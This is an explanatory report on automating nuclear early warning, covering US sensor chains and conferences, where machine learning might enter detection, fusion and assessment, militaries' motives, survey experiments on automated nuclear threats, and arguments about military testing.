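# Automating nuclear early warning: why militaries would do it and what accidents could follow

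## How early warning works and what automating it means

Nuclear early warning means detecting missile launches, judging whether they are an attack, and telling a country's leaders in time for them to act. It is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, links, people and procedures through which leaders control nuclear forces. In *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, Cortino and Murphy (2026) count more than 250 components in the American system, from satellites to ordinary telephone lines. Engineers added these one after another over some seventy years, without an overall design.

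Early warning has been partly automated from the start. Computers detect launches in the sensor data, work out where the missiles are heading and display the result. Most of them run rule-based software, which follows written instructions, so the same input gives the same output and an engineer can trace the reason. With machine learning, developers fit the software's behaviour to example data instead of writing it out. Armed forces are now considering machine learning for early warning, and analysts disagree about whether they should use it. Some expect it to make warning faster and more accurate. Critics fear that a false alarm, a warning of an attack that is not happening, could end in nuclear war. Others doubt this because they expect a military to test such a system before trusting it. Judging between these views requires knowing what happens between a missile launch and the call that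 alerts a president.

### From launch to the president

If a missile were launched from a silo in Russia at a target in North America, US satellites would detect the infrared glow of its burning motor within minutes of liftoff. The current satellites belong to the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) and operate mainly from geosynchronous orbit, where a satellite keeps the same part of the Earth in view. A control station in Colorado combines their data into event reports and sends them on. Once the motor burns out, the glow disappears and radars have to take over.

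*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes the order in which sensors would report a mixed attack by submarine-launched and land-based missiles. Hart and Goldwater were US senators investigating a run of false alarms for the Armed Services Committee. Satellites would detect the missiles' heat first. Within minutes, the PAVE PAWS radars would pick up echoes from the missiles launched by submarines off the coasts. Several minutes later, the radars of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), which look out over the polar routes, would pick up the land-based missiles, and one more radar would detect these near the end of their flight. The radars have had upgrades and new names since then, but the sequence is the same.

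The reports all go to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command in Colorado. Their route became clearer when US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the nuclear forces, released a partly redacted version of an instruction it had issued in 2011. Hayes (2026) goes through it line by line in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*. Each report travels by both a fast link and a slower one that should survive an attack, and the receiving software removes the duplicate. A crew at the warning centre correlates the reports, determines the character of the attack and makes a recommendation to NORAD's commander. The commander, rather than a machine, then judges how confident the national leadership should be that North America is under attack and tells them, though machines have prepared nearly all the information behind that judgement.

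In the system that Hart and Goldwater described, any sign of a threat, even an ambiguous one, brought the duty officers of four command posts into a "missile display conference". The conference ended when NORAD's commander judged whether the data indicated a threat. If a threat seemed possible, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and began precautions to help the forces survive. The top level, the "missile attack conference", would bring in the president. Nobody had convened one as of October 1980.

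At the bottom level, the command posts held 1,622 display conferences in 1979, more than four a day. Most dealt with harmless heat sources or changes to the sensors, but 78 dealt with detections that might have threatened North America. Hart and Goldwater counted four threat assessment conferences over 1979 and 1980, none of which concerned a real attack. So a working warning system routinely produces doubtful reports, and much of its staff's skill lies in dismissing them.

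All this must happen quickly, because a missile from a land silo takes about 30 minutes from launch to impact. In the public version of their report, which also had a secret version, the two senators wrote only that missiles from submarines could take less time. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a space-policy scholar's study of NC3 modernisation, puts the warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack and "only minutes" for regional missiles, submarine missiles and hypersonic weapons. (Hays is not the Hayes cited in the previous paragraphs.)

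The hypersonic figure needs some care, because over intercontinental range a glide vehicle does not arrive much sooner than an ordinary warhead. It goes up on a rocket, separates, and then manoeuvres through the upper atmosphere. Satellites can still detect the rocket, but the defender loses radar time because the glider flies lower and comes over the horizon later. The glider can also turn, which keeps its target uncertain for longer. Cortino and Murphy expect gliders such as Russia's Avangard to cut decision time considerably, but they give no number.

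However much time there is in total, the president has only the middle of it to decide. Detection, confirmation and the conferences take up the first minutes, and the last minutes are needed to send the order and launch the missiles before the incoming warheads land.

### The two-sensor rule

In the US system, two independent kinds of sensor should agree before anyone treats an attack as confirmed, an arrangement officially called dual phenomenology. The sensors should rely on different physics. A satellite registers heat, while a radar registers the echo from a solid object, and few things imitate both. Solar glare can resemble a rocket plume to an infrared sensor, but it gives a radar nothing to track. Hart and Goldwater called the arrangement a fundamental and long-standing design feature. Hays adds that the Defense Department issued guidance restating it after the false alarms of 1979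 and 1980. He also writes that the term "dual phenomenology" is missing from unclassified government documents, but it appears in both the senators' report and the released 2011 instruction.

Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, write that the American system triggers an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. That seems too strong, because in 1980 a satellite detection alone was enough to start a conference, and Hays thinks SBIRS data alone might be enough to wake the president today. The two-sensor rule is better read as a limit on how much confidence an assessment can carry, applied through procedure and training. The president alone decides on nuclear use, and these accounts describe no mechanism that would prevent a decision based on one sensor.

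Coverage is also uneven. Under the 2011 instruction, operators rate the infrared satellites and the radars separately, and a system counts as "green" when it covers at least 75 per cent of a threat area. Up to a quarter of the area can therefore lack one kind of sensor despite a green rating. Hays points to such a gap in the south, where the United States closed radars in Texas and Georgia.

The second sensor need not be a radar. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* gives the example of an infrared satellite paired with a detector of nuclear explosions, which would register the flash at the end of the missile's track. That would be excellent evidence. It would also arrive after the first weapon had gone off, and whether this is too late depends on what the country means to do with its warning. (Whether the two sensors are as independent in practice as on paper is a separate dispute.)

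### What the warning is for

A state under nuclear attack can respond at three moments. Launch on warning means firing after sensors detect the attack but before it lands. Launch under attack, as Hays defines it, means waiting for the first detonations on American or allied territory. Riding out the attack means absorbing the whole strike and answering with whatever survives. Some writers instead use "launch under attack" for a launch before impact on especially good evidence. The United States does not disclose which option it would choose. Hays finds elements of all three in its operational plans and thinks the ambiguity is deliberate, since an attacker who cannot predict the response has less to gain from surprise.

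This choice of when to launch affects the risk of accidents more than almost any detail of the sensors. A state that rides out attacks, or waits for the first explosion, can live through a false alarm because no warheads arrive and the mistake becomes obvious. Only under launch on warning can a state start a nuclear war on sensor data alone, and a ballistic missile, unlike a bomber, cannot be recalled. False alarms are still dangerous under a more cautious posture, since forces may go on alert and frighten the other side, but that posture removes the most direct path from a wrong reading to a launch.

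### Five jobs for a machine

Automation means giving a machine a step that a person used to do. Early warning has five such steps: detecting an event, classifying it, combining data from many sensors, assessing whether the combined data indicate an attack, and recommending what to do.

Early warning was first built to detect bombers, which took hours to arrive. In the 1950s the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, or SAGE, used one of the first computer networks to turn radar data into a common picture and to connect the centres that directed fighters and anti-aircraft missiles. The Soviet intercontinental missile of 1957 could cover the distance in under thirty minutes, and the existing Arctic radar line could not detect it. The Air Force built BMEWS in response, and from 1970 added the infrared satellites of the Defense Support Program (DSP), the predecessor of SBIRS. NORAD's missile-warning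 computers came into operation in 1966, and according to *Missile System Review* (1981), by the US Congress's auditor, GAO, officials already knew that the machines would not meet growing requirements for long. *Defensive Watch*, a Cold War account in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes which steps were automated at the time. Sensors sent launch data to NORAD automatically, but a human duty director then contacted the sensor sites and told the conference whether the launch was a threat.

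The division of work between software and people has not changed much. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes today's missile-warning systems as using rule-based software to identify a launch and its trajectory, then passing the result to human operators for validation. The effect of machine learning would differ from step to step.

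The satellites' processors compare each infrared signature with those of known missiles, and the system generates an alert if the match or the signal is strong enough to pass a set threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more faint launches but also causes more false alarms from aurora, sun glare and burning gas. Raising it reduces false alarms but increases the risk of a missed attack, meaning a real one that the system reports too late or not at all. Strategic Command calls this balance adjustable in its instruction and adds that "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated".

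They also balance speed against false reports differently for different users. Commanders in a theatre of war, facing short-range missiles that arrive very quickly, have accepted more false reports to get faster warning, but warning of an attack on the homeland has to be "unambiguous". Hayes notes that the same satellites and ground stations serve both.

A learned detector could do better than a single threshold because it could use how a signal brightens, moves and fades over several seconds to distinguish a plume from a glint of the same brightness. Saltini and colleagues expect this kind of pattern recognition to be faster and more efficient than current methods. It would improve the tradeoff between false alarms and missed attacks but not eliminate it, and the improvement would hold only for events that resemble the training data.

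The next step is to classify the missile by its type and by whom it threatens. Much of this is geometry. Under the 2011 instruction, a launch counts as a missile threat if it could endanger North America, the waters within 100 nautical miles of its coast, Hawaii, US forces, allies or other national security interests. Planned American and Canadian launches have a separate class. Radar software also tries to tell warheads from debris and decoys. This last task attracts machine-learning developers most, because the differences are subtle and decoys are designed to defeat simple rules. But the boundary between "warhead" and "decoy" would then lie in a model's fitted parameters, where an engineer cannot read it as a written criterion.

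Sensor fusion combines data from many sensors into one picture. The United States has used rule-based methods to do this for decades, and fusion is where newer methods have come closest to the warning system. NORAD's Pathfinder tool draws on more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors whose data used to sit in separate systems. Mishra and Reiner list it among the uses of machine learning and report that it lets operators assess threats faster. Hays describes plans to go further with software that would hand tracking duties from one radar to another in real time. Fusion is also the step where machine learning could interfere with the two-sensor rule. An officer who sees separate infrared and radar reports can check that there are two, but if a model merges everything into a single score, the officer may not be able to tell whether it rests on two sensors or one.

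During assessment, software calculates each incoming weapon's trajectory, point of impact and time to impact, and checks the tracks against intelligence databases to help the commander decide whether the alarm is genuine. A machine-learning system could also make its own assessment, for example by estimating the probability that an attack is under way, and could consider evidence from outside the sensors, such as unusual movements of the other side's forces. The commander, who now starts from the tracks, would then start from the system's estimate.

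Recommending a response is the step closest to the use of weapons. Command centres already have software that shows leaders under time pressure their options and the consequences of each. Saltini and colleagues foresee tools that would propose courses of action within moments, with people still making the final choice.

Experts disagree about how much of this is under way. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green judged machine learning too immature to run nuclear operations without human control, and thought cautious government bureaucracies were unlikely to be early adopters. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, saw no evidence in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command, control and communications systems, though he thought its arrival in neighbouring systems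 "all but certain". Two months earlier, Saltini and colleagues had considered it highly likely that the integration of advanced AI had already begun.

Neither of the 2025 claims is well supported. Saltini and her co-authors infer theirs from official speeches and from research agreements between AI companies and the American weapons laboratories, and such agreements provide little information about warning systems. But Shanahan's statement about intentions is hard to reconcile with testimony from March 2025 that he quotes. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", and he spoke of adopting it into the nuclear systems architecture. The intention looks clear, but it is not known which of the five steps it covers.

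### Automated warning is not automated launch

Public discussion of AI and nuclear weapons tends to focus on a machine that fires them. The nearest real example is the Soviet system Perimeter, known in the West as the "Dead Hand". Horowitz and colleagues call it semi-automated and caution that accounts of it differ. Officers would switch it on in a crisis. Its light, radiation, seismic and pressure sensors would then look for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If they detected one, the system would check whether it could still reach the General Staff and wait between about 15 minutes and an hour for an order to halt. In the best-known accounts, authority to launch then passed to a small crew in a bunker.

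Perimeter automated the decision to retaliate and its execution. It responded to explosions and lost communications, so a mistaken report of incoming missiles would not have been enough to set it off. With automated warning, a human still decides whether to launch, but relies on information that machines have assembled. If that information is false, it can do damage even with every human safeguard on launch intact.

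Governments have found it easier to renounce automated launch than to define limits on automated warning. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their agreement does not cover warning. Cotton went somewhat further in testimony, promising a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions, which must include warning. But an operator who confirms a machine's report in ten seconds is also in the loop, so the promise does not ensure careful review. Shanahan thinks governments understand the danger of automated launch and can prohibit it fairly easily, and worries more about AI that shapes what leaders believe without their knowing it.

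### Other countries, and what stays secret

Most of this describes the United States, because it publishes the most. Russia's system is the most similar. It is large and decades old, with satellites, radars and hundreds of other parts serving a single decision-maker, and it is due for the same awkward modernisation, in which engineers must replace components without ever switching the whole system off. China, by contrast, had little early warning for a long time and planned to ride out an attack. According to the US Defense Department, it has more recently been building infrared satellites and large radars and moving towards launch on warning. Saltini and colleagues describe China's NC3 as much simpler than the American or Russian systems and free of Cold War hardware, which lets it adopt new technology faster. But China has also had less time to learn how its sensors go wrong. There is little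 reliable public information about the software that Russia or China uses.

Even the United States keeps secret much of what would show how well its system performs, though outsiders can learn where most of the radars are and who joins which conference. The 2011 instruction contains ten measures of effectiveness for evaluating missile warning, and the censors removed all ten. They also removed how the warning centres would carry on if both main processing sites failed. Hays notes that the directives governing certification, the formal decision that a system may be used in nuclear command and control, are secret as well. The instruction itself is fifteen years old and may no longer be in force.

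Outsiders argue about the safety of automated warning without seeing the test results, so they have to reason partly from how they expect the people in charge to behave. Those people have strong motives to be careful. American nuclear forces work under what Cortino and Murphy call an "always/never" requirement, which means the weapons must always work when the president orders their use and must never go off by accident or without that order. Officers know that a wrong warning could end in nuclear war. Militaries also have money, time and laboratories, and they test aircraft, reactors and missiles for years before relying on them. These are reasons to doubt that a military would put a dangerous warning system into service.

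## Why militaries want to automate warning

Several of the most senior officers who run early warning have asked for more automation, even though they have good reasons to be careful. Advocates regard automation as a safety measure because small crews now have to interpret more and more data in little time, and people under pressure make mistakes too.

### New missiles and more data

Engineers designed the American warning system to watch for ballistic missiles, which are fairly easy to follow. Once the motor cuts out, the warhead coasts along a path that a computer can predict from a short stretch of radar track. In March 2025 General Stephen Whiting, the head of US Space Command, told senators that current systems are "optimized against traditional ballistic missiles" rather than the more advanced missiles already in service (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Department of Defense Authorization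 for Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2026*, 2026). He wanted satellites that can follow a missile through its whole flight, including the long period when the motor is off.

Some new weapons can also come from unexpected directions. One senator at the hearing recalled that China had sent a hypersonic vehicle around the Earth before it landed. Such a weapon could approach North America from the south, where Hays found a gap in radar coverage.

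Each remedy adds sensors, which produce more data. NORAD's Pathfinder tool already draws on more than 300 sensors, far more than a shift of officers could watch one by one. Working out which reports describe the same object is harder still. If two satellites each detect the same ten objects, there are more than 3.6 million ways to pair up the detections, and only one is right. Software can pair them using rules about speed and direction. These rules work well while the objects are far apart, but less well when warheads, decoys and debris fly in a tight cluster or when an object turns. Advocates expect a trained model to do better in those cases.

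### Fewer errors of both kinds

The central claim for automating nuclear warning is that better software would be more accurate, since a faster system that made more mistakes would be useless. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) sets out this claim before reporting its own experiments. (Horowitz also co-wrote the more sceptical study of 2019 and later became a Pentagon official.) Better software would raise fewer false alarms, and so create fewer occasions for retaliating against an attack that never happened. It would also miss fewer real attacks, which matters for deterrence because an enemy who expects to strike undetected has more reason to try.

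Moving the alarm threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Extra information can reduce both. Suppose that a sensor gives every event a brightness score, that the scores for missiles and for harmless events follow bell curves of the same width, and that the average for missiles is three standard deviations higher (a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average). With the threshold halfway between the averages, the system misses about 6.7 per cent of missiles and raises an alarm for about 6.7 per cent of harmless events.

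A warning system can also use a second measurement, such as how the light flickers. If this measurement separates missiles from harmless events equally well and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, the combined score puts the averages for missiles and harmless events 3 × √2, or about 4.2, standard deviations apart. The rates of missed missiles and false alarms both fall to about 1.7 per cent.

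The numbers are invented, but the reasoning is sound and makes a good case for sensor fusion. The argument depends on the measurements going wrong for unrelated reasons. If sunlight on a high cloud can distort both the brightness and the flicker, measuring both helps much less. The argument also depends on knowing how a real attack would score. Nobody has sensor data from a nuclear war, which limits how well any test could confirm the lower error rates.

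Some Chinese scholars make a similar case. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026), written for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, surveys their work. Chen and Zhu, writing for a Tsinghua University research centre in 2018, argued that distrustful nuclear states have to guess at each other's intentions, and that better reconnaissance would give their leaders more credible information. Zhang, of Dalian Maritime University, wrote in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable and misjudgement less likely. If they are right, a state benefits even when its rival's warning system improves, because a rival that can see that no attack is coming has less reason to panic.

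### What officials have asked for

*Statement of General Anthony J. Cotton* (Cotton, 2025), Strategic Command's annual posture statement to Congress, lists missile threat assessment among the command's responsibilities. In it, Cotton promises to use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" and asks for data scientists with AI expertise and advanced computing platforms that work at several levels of classification. In an October 2024 speech, which Saalman quotes, he called AI a "force multiplier" and said it must never make the decisions itself.

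His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, sounded more urgent at an intelligence conference in Florida in August 2026. He said the nation that first fully harnesses AI responsibly for sensing, analysis and command and control "will have a profound, possibly existential advantage". According to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*, he also wanted the military to combine space-based sensors with intelligence sources, and said that AI can flag signs of change long before a human analyst spots them.

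This last benefit probably concerns preparations for war, such as submarines leaving port, which analysts follow over days or weeks. Software could be very useful for that without having any part in judging a launch already under way. Correll also complained that too many tools never get beyond demonstrations. He said he wanted ones that "a commander refuses to deploy without", which implies that commanders would depend on them as well as value them.

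Lawmakers and advisers have mainly sought to limit automation of the launch order. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up, recommended that the United States publicly affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and seek the same commitment from Russia and China. The recommendation puts no limit on automated warning. In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise "the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The passage that Hays quotes mentions the functioning of weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the need for positive human action in carrying out the president's decision, but not early warning. The wording leaves open whether a machine that produced false warnings would count as compromising a safeguard.

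The most detailed request came in September 2026 from the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes the office's call for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". The office wants software that merges live video, satellite imagery, radar and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated picture of threats. It says existing tools have difficulty distinguishing closely spaced objects and keeping their threat models current.

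The software should produce results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. Each alert should include a confidence score. Some alerts would go to an analyst who takes part in each decision, some to a person who only supervises, and some straight into automated workflows. The software should also connect to other command-and-control systems so that it can drive them directly.

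The required data rate is only 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, about as much as one streamed film, with bursts of up to five gigabytes. The variety of the data seems to be a greater difficulty than its volume. Contractors must demonstrate significant improvements in speed and accuracy over existing systems, though Peck mentions no maximum rate of false alarms.

Peck presents the project as part of missile defence, where operators may have seconds to assign an interceptor and a false alarm can waste an expensive missile. The project is not a certified nuclear warning system. A five-second limit suits missile defence, but it would make little difference to a president who has 15 to 30 minutes of warning. The request still matters for nuclear warning because, as Hayes noted, the two missions share satellites and ground stations. A fusion tool that did well in missile defence would be an obvious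 candidate for the nuclear mission. Its confidence scores could also reach the officers who assess nuclear attacks before anyone had formally decided to automate their work.

### Why China and Russia may want it more

The United States keeps many of its warheads on submarines that are hard to find, so it could lose its silos and still retaliate. A state that expects to lose most of its missiles in a first strike has a stronger reason to detect an attack early.

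Chinese planners worry about this. China has about 620 warheads in total, while the United States and Russia each have around 1,800 deployed, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026). China has also built about 320 launch silos in its northern deserts. A silo cannot move, and an attacker can learn its position from satellite pictures. If enough accurate warheads are on their way, the surest way to save the missile inside is to launch it before they land, which requires early warning.

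Other Chinese missiles are on mobile launchers, which survive by staying hidden. Saalman reports Chen and Zhu's argument that American progress in tracking such launchers had made China and Russia more afraid of losing their ability to retaliate. In their view, AI could increase the pressure on leaders to strike first just by making retaliation look doubtful, even if it couldn't find every launcher. Chris Buckley of the New York Times reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies and found the same worry that AI will help American forces detect, track and strike Chinese missiles faster. China's motive for automating its warning therefore comes partly from American automation of the search for targets.

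Beijing's official position is consistent with this, as is the US Defense Department's view that China is moving towards launch on warning. In a white paper of November 2025, Beijing repeated its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, and included "strategic early warning" and "rapid response" among the capabilities it wants. But a country that launches on a false warning breaks such a pledge, because its intended retaliation is actually a first strike. Chinese leaders therefore need warning to be accurate as well as fast.

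China is also trying to fill gaps in its sensor coverage. Saalman lists reports of over-the-horizon radars, radars for detecting stealthy aircraft and low-flying cruise missiles, and warning satellites. The network is still growing and has blind spots, some of which software can cover by combining partial views. But China has a short record of false alarms, so developers have less data to train and test such software on. In a nuclear campaign, orders would probably go from the Central Military Commission, the top military body, to the launch units, bypassing regional commands. That saves time but removes officers who might question a doubtful report.

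This evidence about China needs care because, as Saalman points out, Chinese academic work on the subject draws on Western writing. A Chinese article about AI in early warning may reflect American plans or worries more than China's own programme. Chinese experts also disagree. Lu, a former head of a research centre on cyberspace governance, has warned that opaque AI in nuclear control systems could complicate decisions and make people doubt the system during an emergency.

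Russia's fear of a first strike dates back at least to the Soviet era, when the Soviet Union built a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of one by the United States. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, Soviet officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm what they already believed about American aggressiveness. The skewed results contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union put nuclear forces on higher readiness during a NATO exercise.

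Perimeter, a semi-automated retaliation system, came from the related fear that an attack would kill the leadership before it could respond. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) think the same fear could lead states to automate nuclear command today, especially if they also expect to lose a conventional war quickly. VRYAN and Perimeter show that Moscow has turned to machines when it felt threatened, but they are weak evidence of its current plans for early warning. There is much less public evidence about those plans than about China's.

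### Who gets the minutes saved

Advocates also argue that faster warning gives leaders more time to think. The claim amounts to a subtraction. Let F be the missile's flight time, W the time the warning system needs to detect the attack and report it with confidence, and L the time needed to send a launch order and get the missiles out of their silos. The time left for deliberation, D, is

D = F − W − L

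If a flight lasts 30 minutes, and W is 8 minutes and L is 7 (both invented figures), the president has 15 minutes. If better software cuts W to 3 minutes, the president has 20.

The arithmetic is correct, and General Cotton made a similar point at the March 2025 hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee. When a senator asked about the radio frequencies that military radars use, Cotton replied that losing early detection "takes away decision space". But leaders gain five minutes for deliberation only if F and L stay the same and they choose to use the time that way. Military planners might prefer to launch earlier, so that the missiles are well clear of their silos before the first warheads arrive. An enemy could also cancel the gain by placing missiles closer. Leaders might also spend the time waiting for radars to confirm what a satellite has detected, since an earlier report is not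 necessarily more certain.

Strategic Command's phrase "accelerate human decision-making" could mean either doing the staff work faster, so that the president can think for longer, or reaching the decision sooner.

Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that the United States could cut its nuclear decision process from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to "90 seconds or less", the New York Times reported in November 2026. It is hard to know how seriously to take this number, because Stanciuc gives no calculation behind it. The researchers may have counted nearly the whole flight as decision time, since 15 to 30 minutes is roughly the warning time for an intercontinental attack. Their estimate is also about what the United States could do, and is not evidence that Washington intends to do it.

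The estimate is more useful as a sign of how American improvements look to China. A president who can decide in 90 seconds may still choose to wait 20 minutes, but Chinese planners cannot count on that. They have to consider that the United States might find their launchers and order a strike before they could react. If they respond by automating their own warning and keeping more missiles ready to fire, they will have less time to notice their own mistakes, and the minutes the Americans gained will have made a mistaken Chinese launch more likely. Chen and Zhu feared that such an arms race could push countries into deploying unsafe AI, although whether haste weakens testing is an empirical question.

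The argument that automation gives leaders more time is most convincing for a state that does not launch on warning. Such a state can use the extra minutes to move its leaders to safety and get its bombers into the air, and it has no launch deadline to move earlier. For a state that does launch on warning, the benefit depends on whether its leaders would use the minutes to check the alarm, which outsiders cannot verify.

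### Threats that nobody can call off

All these motives assume that a state wants accurate warning. Schwartz and Horowitz tested a different motive, making nuclear threats more believable. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite destruction in return. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear bargaining, compared the contest to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out his steering wheel has an advantage, because the other driver can see that he can no longer swerve. Handing the launch decision to a computer might make a nuclear threat more believable in a similar way.

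Schwartz and Horowitz examined this in three surveys of the British public and members of parliament (MPs), all using the same basic story. In 2030 Russia has invaded Estonia, and President Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. All respondents first read a version with a vague threat, then one in which Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries. In the human-controlled form of this threat, the decision to launch stayed with Putin, while in the automated form an AI system would launch as soon as Russia's early-warning systems detected a NATO attack.

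After each version, respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and said whether they would support crossing it. Members of the public read only one of the two explicit threats, assigned at random. There were so few MPs that each read both, in random order. After the first survey, the researchers toned down the wording by removing a sentence which stressed that a computer would make the final decision in place of Putin.

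| Survey | Sample | Belief that Russia would use nuclear weapons | Opposition to crossing the line | Perceived risk of accidental use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 800 members of the public | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher: 20 per cent strongly opposed, against 10.9 per cent | More than 13 points higher |
| February 2024 | About 1,060 members of the public | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
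| October 2024 | 117 MPs | No significant difference | Higher: support for crossing about 9 points lower | No significant difference |

The MPs put the chance of a Russian nuclear strike at about 39 per cent whether or not a computer was in charge, yet automation made them less willing to defy the threat. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate when facing a machine that nobody could bargain with, and preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented threat would make backing down easier to justify to voters.

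In their 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz call the threat's advantage, changes of 9 to 13 points, "meaningful but modest". Russia's threat was also easier to believe in the surveys than it would be in reality, because respondents learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. A real government would have to convince its enemies that its system was on without showing them the software, and they would know that it had a reason to bluff.

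More importantly for early warning, Schwartz and Horowitz tested automated launch and left automated warning to future research. Russia's warning systems appear in the survey scenario only as the trigger, and the surveys did not vary how accurate these systems were or how much of their work a machine did. If a state automates only the warning, people can still decide not to launch. The credibility motive therefore applies mainly to a state that wants to threaten automated launch, since it would need sensors that can set off the launch without a person.

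Looking dangerous can help such a state. The public thought automation made an accidental launch more likely, and Schwartz and Horowitz point out that this fear might encourage the other side to back down. A government that benefits from the fear has less reason to reassure anyone that its system is safe, even if its own officers want the system to work.

The MPs did not share the public's fear. They put the risk of an accidental launch at about 28 per cent with automation and 26 per cent without, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that policymakers may have more faith than the public in the testing a country would do before deploying such a system. The survey did not measure the MPs' reasons, so this is a guess.

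## The argument that military testing keeps unsafe automation out

Some people who have worked on defence policy, including Horowitz himself up to a point, share the trust in military testing that he and Schwartz suspected in the MPs. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026), he accepts that fully automating early warning would make an accident more likely, but asks why any military would do it when modern forces test their systems so strictly. Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office until 2024, describes validation as a key obstacle to using AI in critical American systems. Validation means gathering evidence that a system does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it. If nobody can produce that evidence for a machine-learning warning system, the military should not approve it.

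Horowitz also argues that militaries have an incentive to reject unsafe systems, because they want their systems to work and a warning system with serious safety flaws does not work. One objection is that armed forces everywhere run computer networks with known security holes. He replies that such a network works well unless someone hacks it, while an algorithm can also fail because its developers had too little training data or because someone applies it to the wrong job. This helps his case because a fault that doesn't depend on an attack can show up in an ordinary trial, and officers can then reject the system. But it will show up only if the trial includes the conditions that trigger it.

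Officers also like to keep control of their most destructive weapons. In 2016, General Robin Rand, who commanded the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, said the plan was for the B-21 bomber, then in development, to have a crew. "I like the man in the loop," he added. The United States chose not to pursue an uncrewed nuclear version.

Military caution can even go too far. Union generals in the American Civil War probably hurt their army by distrusting repeating rifles, which already worked well, and preferring familiar muzzle-loaders. Horowitz calls such distrust of working technology a trust gap. He expects it to follow an early period of hype, when people overrate a technology, and expects experience to correct both mistakes eventually. During the hype, a military might accept software that causes a false alarm, and it might later turn down software that could have exposed one.

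The argument from caution depends on timing. Horowitz thinks the danger is greatest when there is enough enthusiasm to deploy an algorithm with unsolved safety problems. In August 2026, Admiral Correll spoke of a "possibly existential advantage", which sounds closer to that enthusiasm than to a trust gap.

### Leaders who will not give up the decision

Peter Singer, a strategist who writes about military technology, is more confident. In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, Singer (2026) argues that political leaders would never let a machine make the most important decision of their lives, or follow its advice against their own judgement. He thinks that merely proposing this in a democracy would end a career. Autocrats are even less willing to share power. Under China's "Chairman Responsibility System", only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads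 the Communist Party, can order a nuclear launch.

Singer adds that militaries have little use for AI in fighting a nuclear war. They want it for conventional campaigns, in which targets move and forces repeat the same cycle of finding, striking and checking targets for weeks. In the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, for example, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets. Nuclear planners, by contrast, mostly choose large targets in advance. Singer also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

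Most of this evidence is about launch, so it applies poorly to warning. A president who receives a warning prepared by a machine gives up no authority, so vanity and politics offer little protection. The haystack comparison works against Singer here, because a warning crew does have to find the needle, a real missile among many harmless heat sources, within minutes. He says militaries want AI for that kind of work. The Chinese requests also reveal little about warning, because a request to improve radar processing need not mention nuclear decisions.

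Two of his points do carry over. An AI system in this role would have to resist an enemy who feeds it misleading data, and developers have no data from a nuclear war to train it on. Both problems are at least as serious for software that judges whether an attack is under way. But they keep an unsafe system out of service only if someone finds the weakness before crews start to rely on it.

### Always and never

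American nuclear forces have a demanding standard for finding such weaknesses, the "always/never" requirement. Weapons must always work when properly ordered, which Hays calls positive control, and never work otherwise, which he calls negative control. These goals conflict. For example, a coded lock on a warhead makes theft or mutiny less dangerous, but it adds a step that can fail when the order is genuine.

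Early warning affects both positive and negative control, though not equally. A missed attack directly threatens positive control, since the missiles may be destroyed in their silos before the president can order their use. Negative control, the "never" half, is officially defined as preventing unauthorised use, so it does not cover a launch ordered by a president who believes a false alarm. That order would be valid, the codes would be correct and the locks would open as they should.

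Even so, the requirement helps explain why planners have preferred rule-based software. "Never" covers every possible input, including those no tester has tried. Suppose a program raises an alert only when an infrared signal stays above a set brightness for a set number of seconds and moves like a rising rocket. An engineer can list the conditions that satisfy this rule and confirm that nothing else will. If the rule changes, the engineer can compare the two versions and retest whatever depends on the rule.

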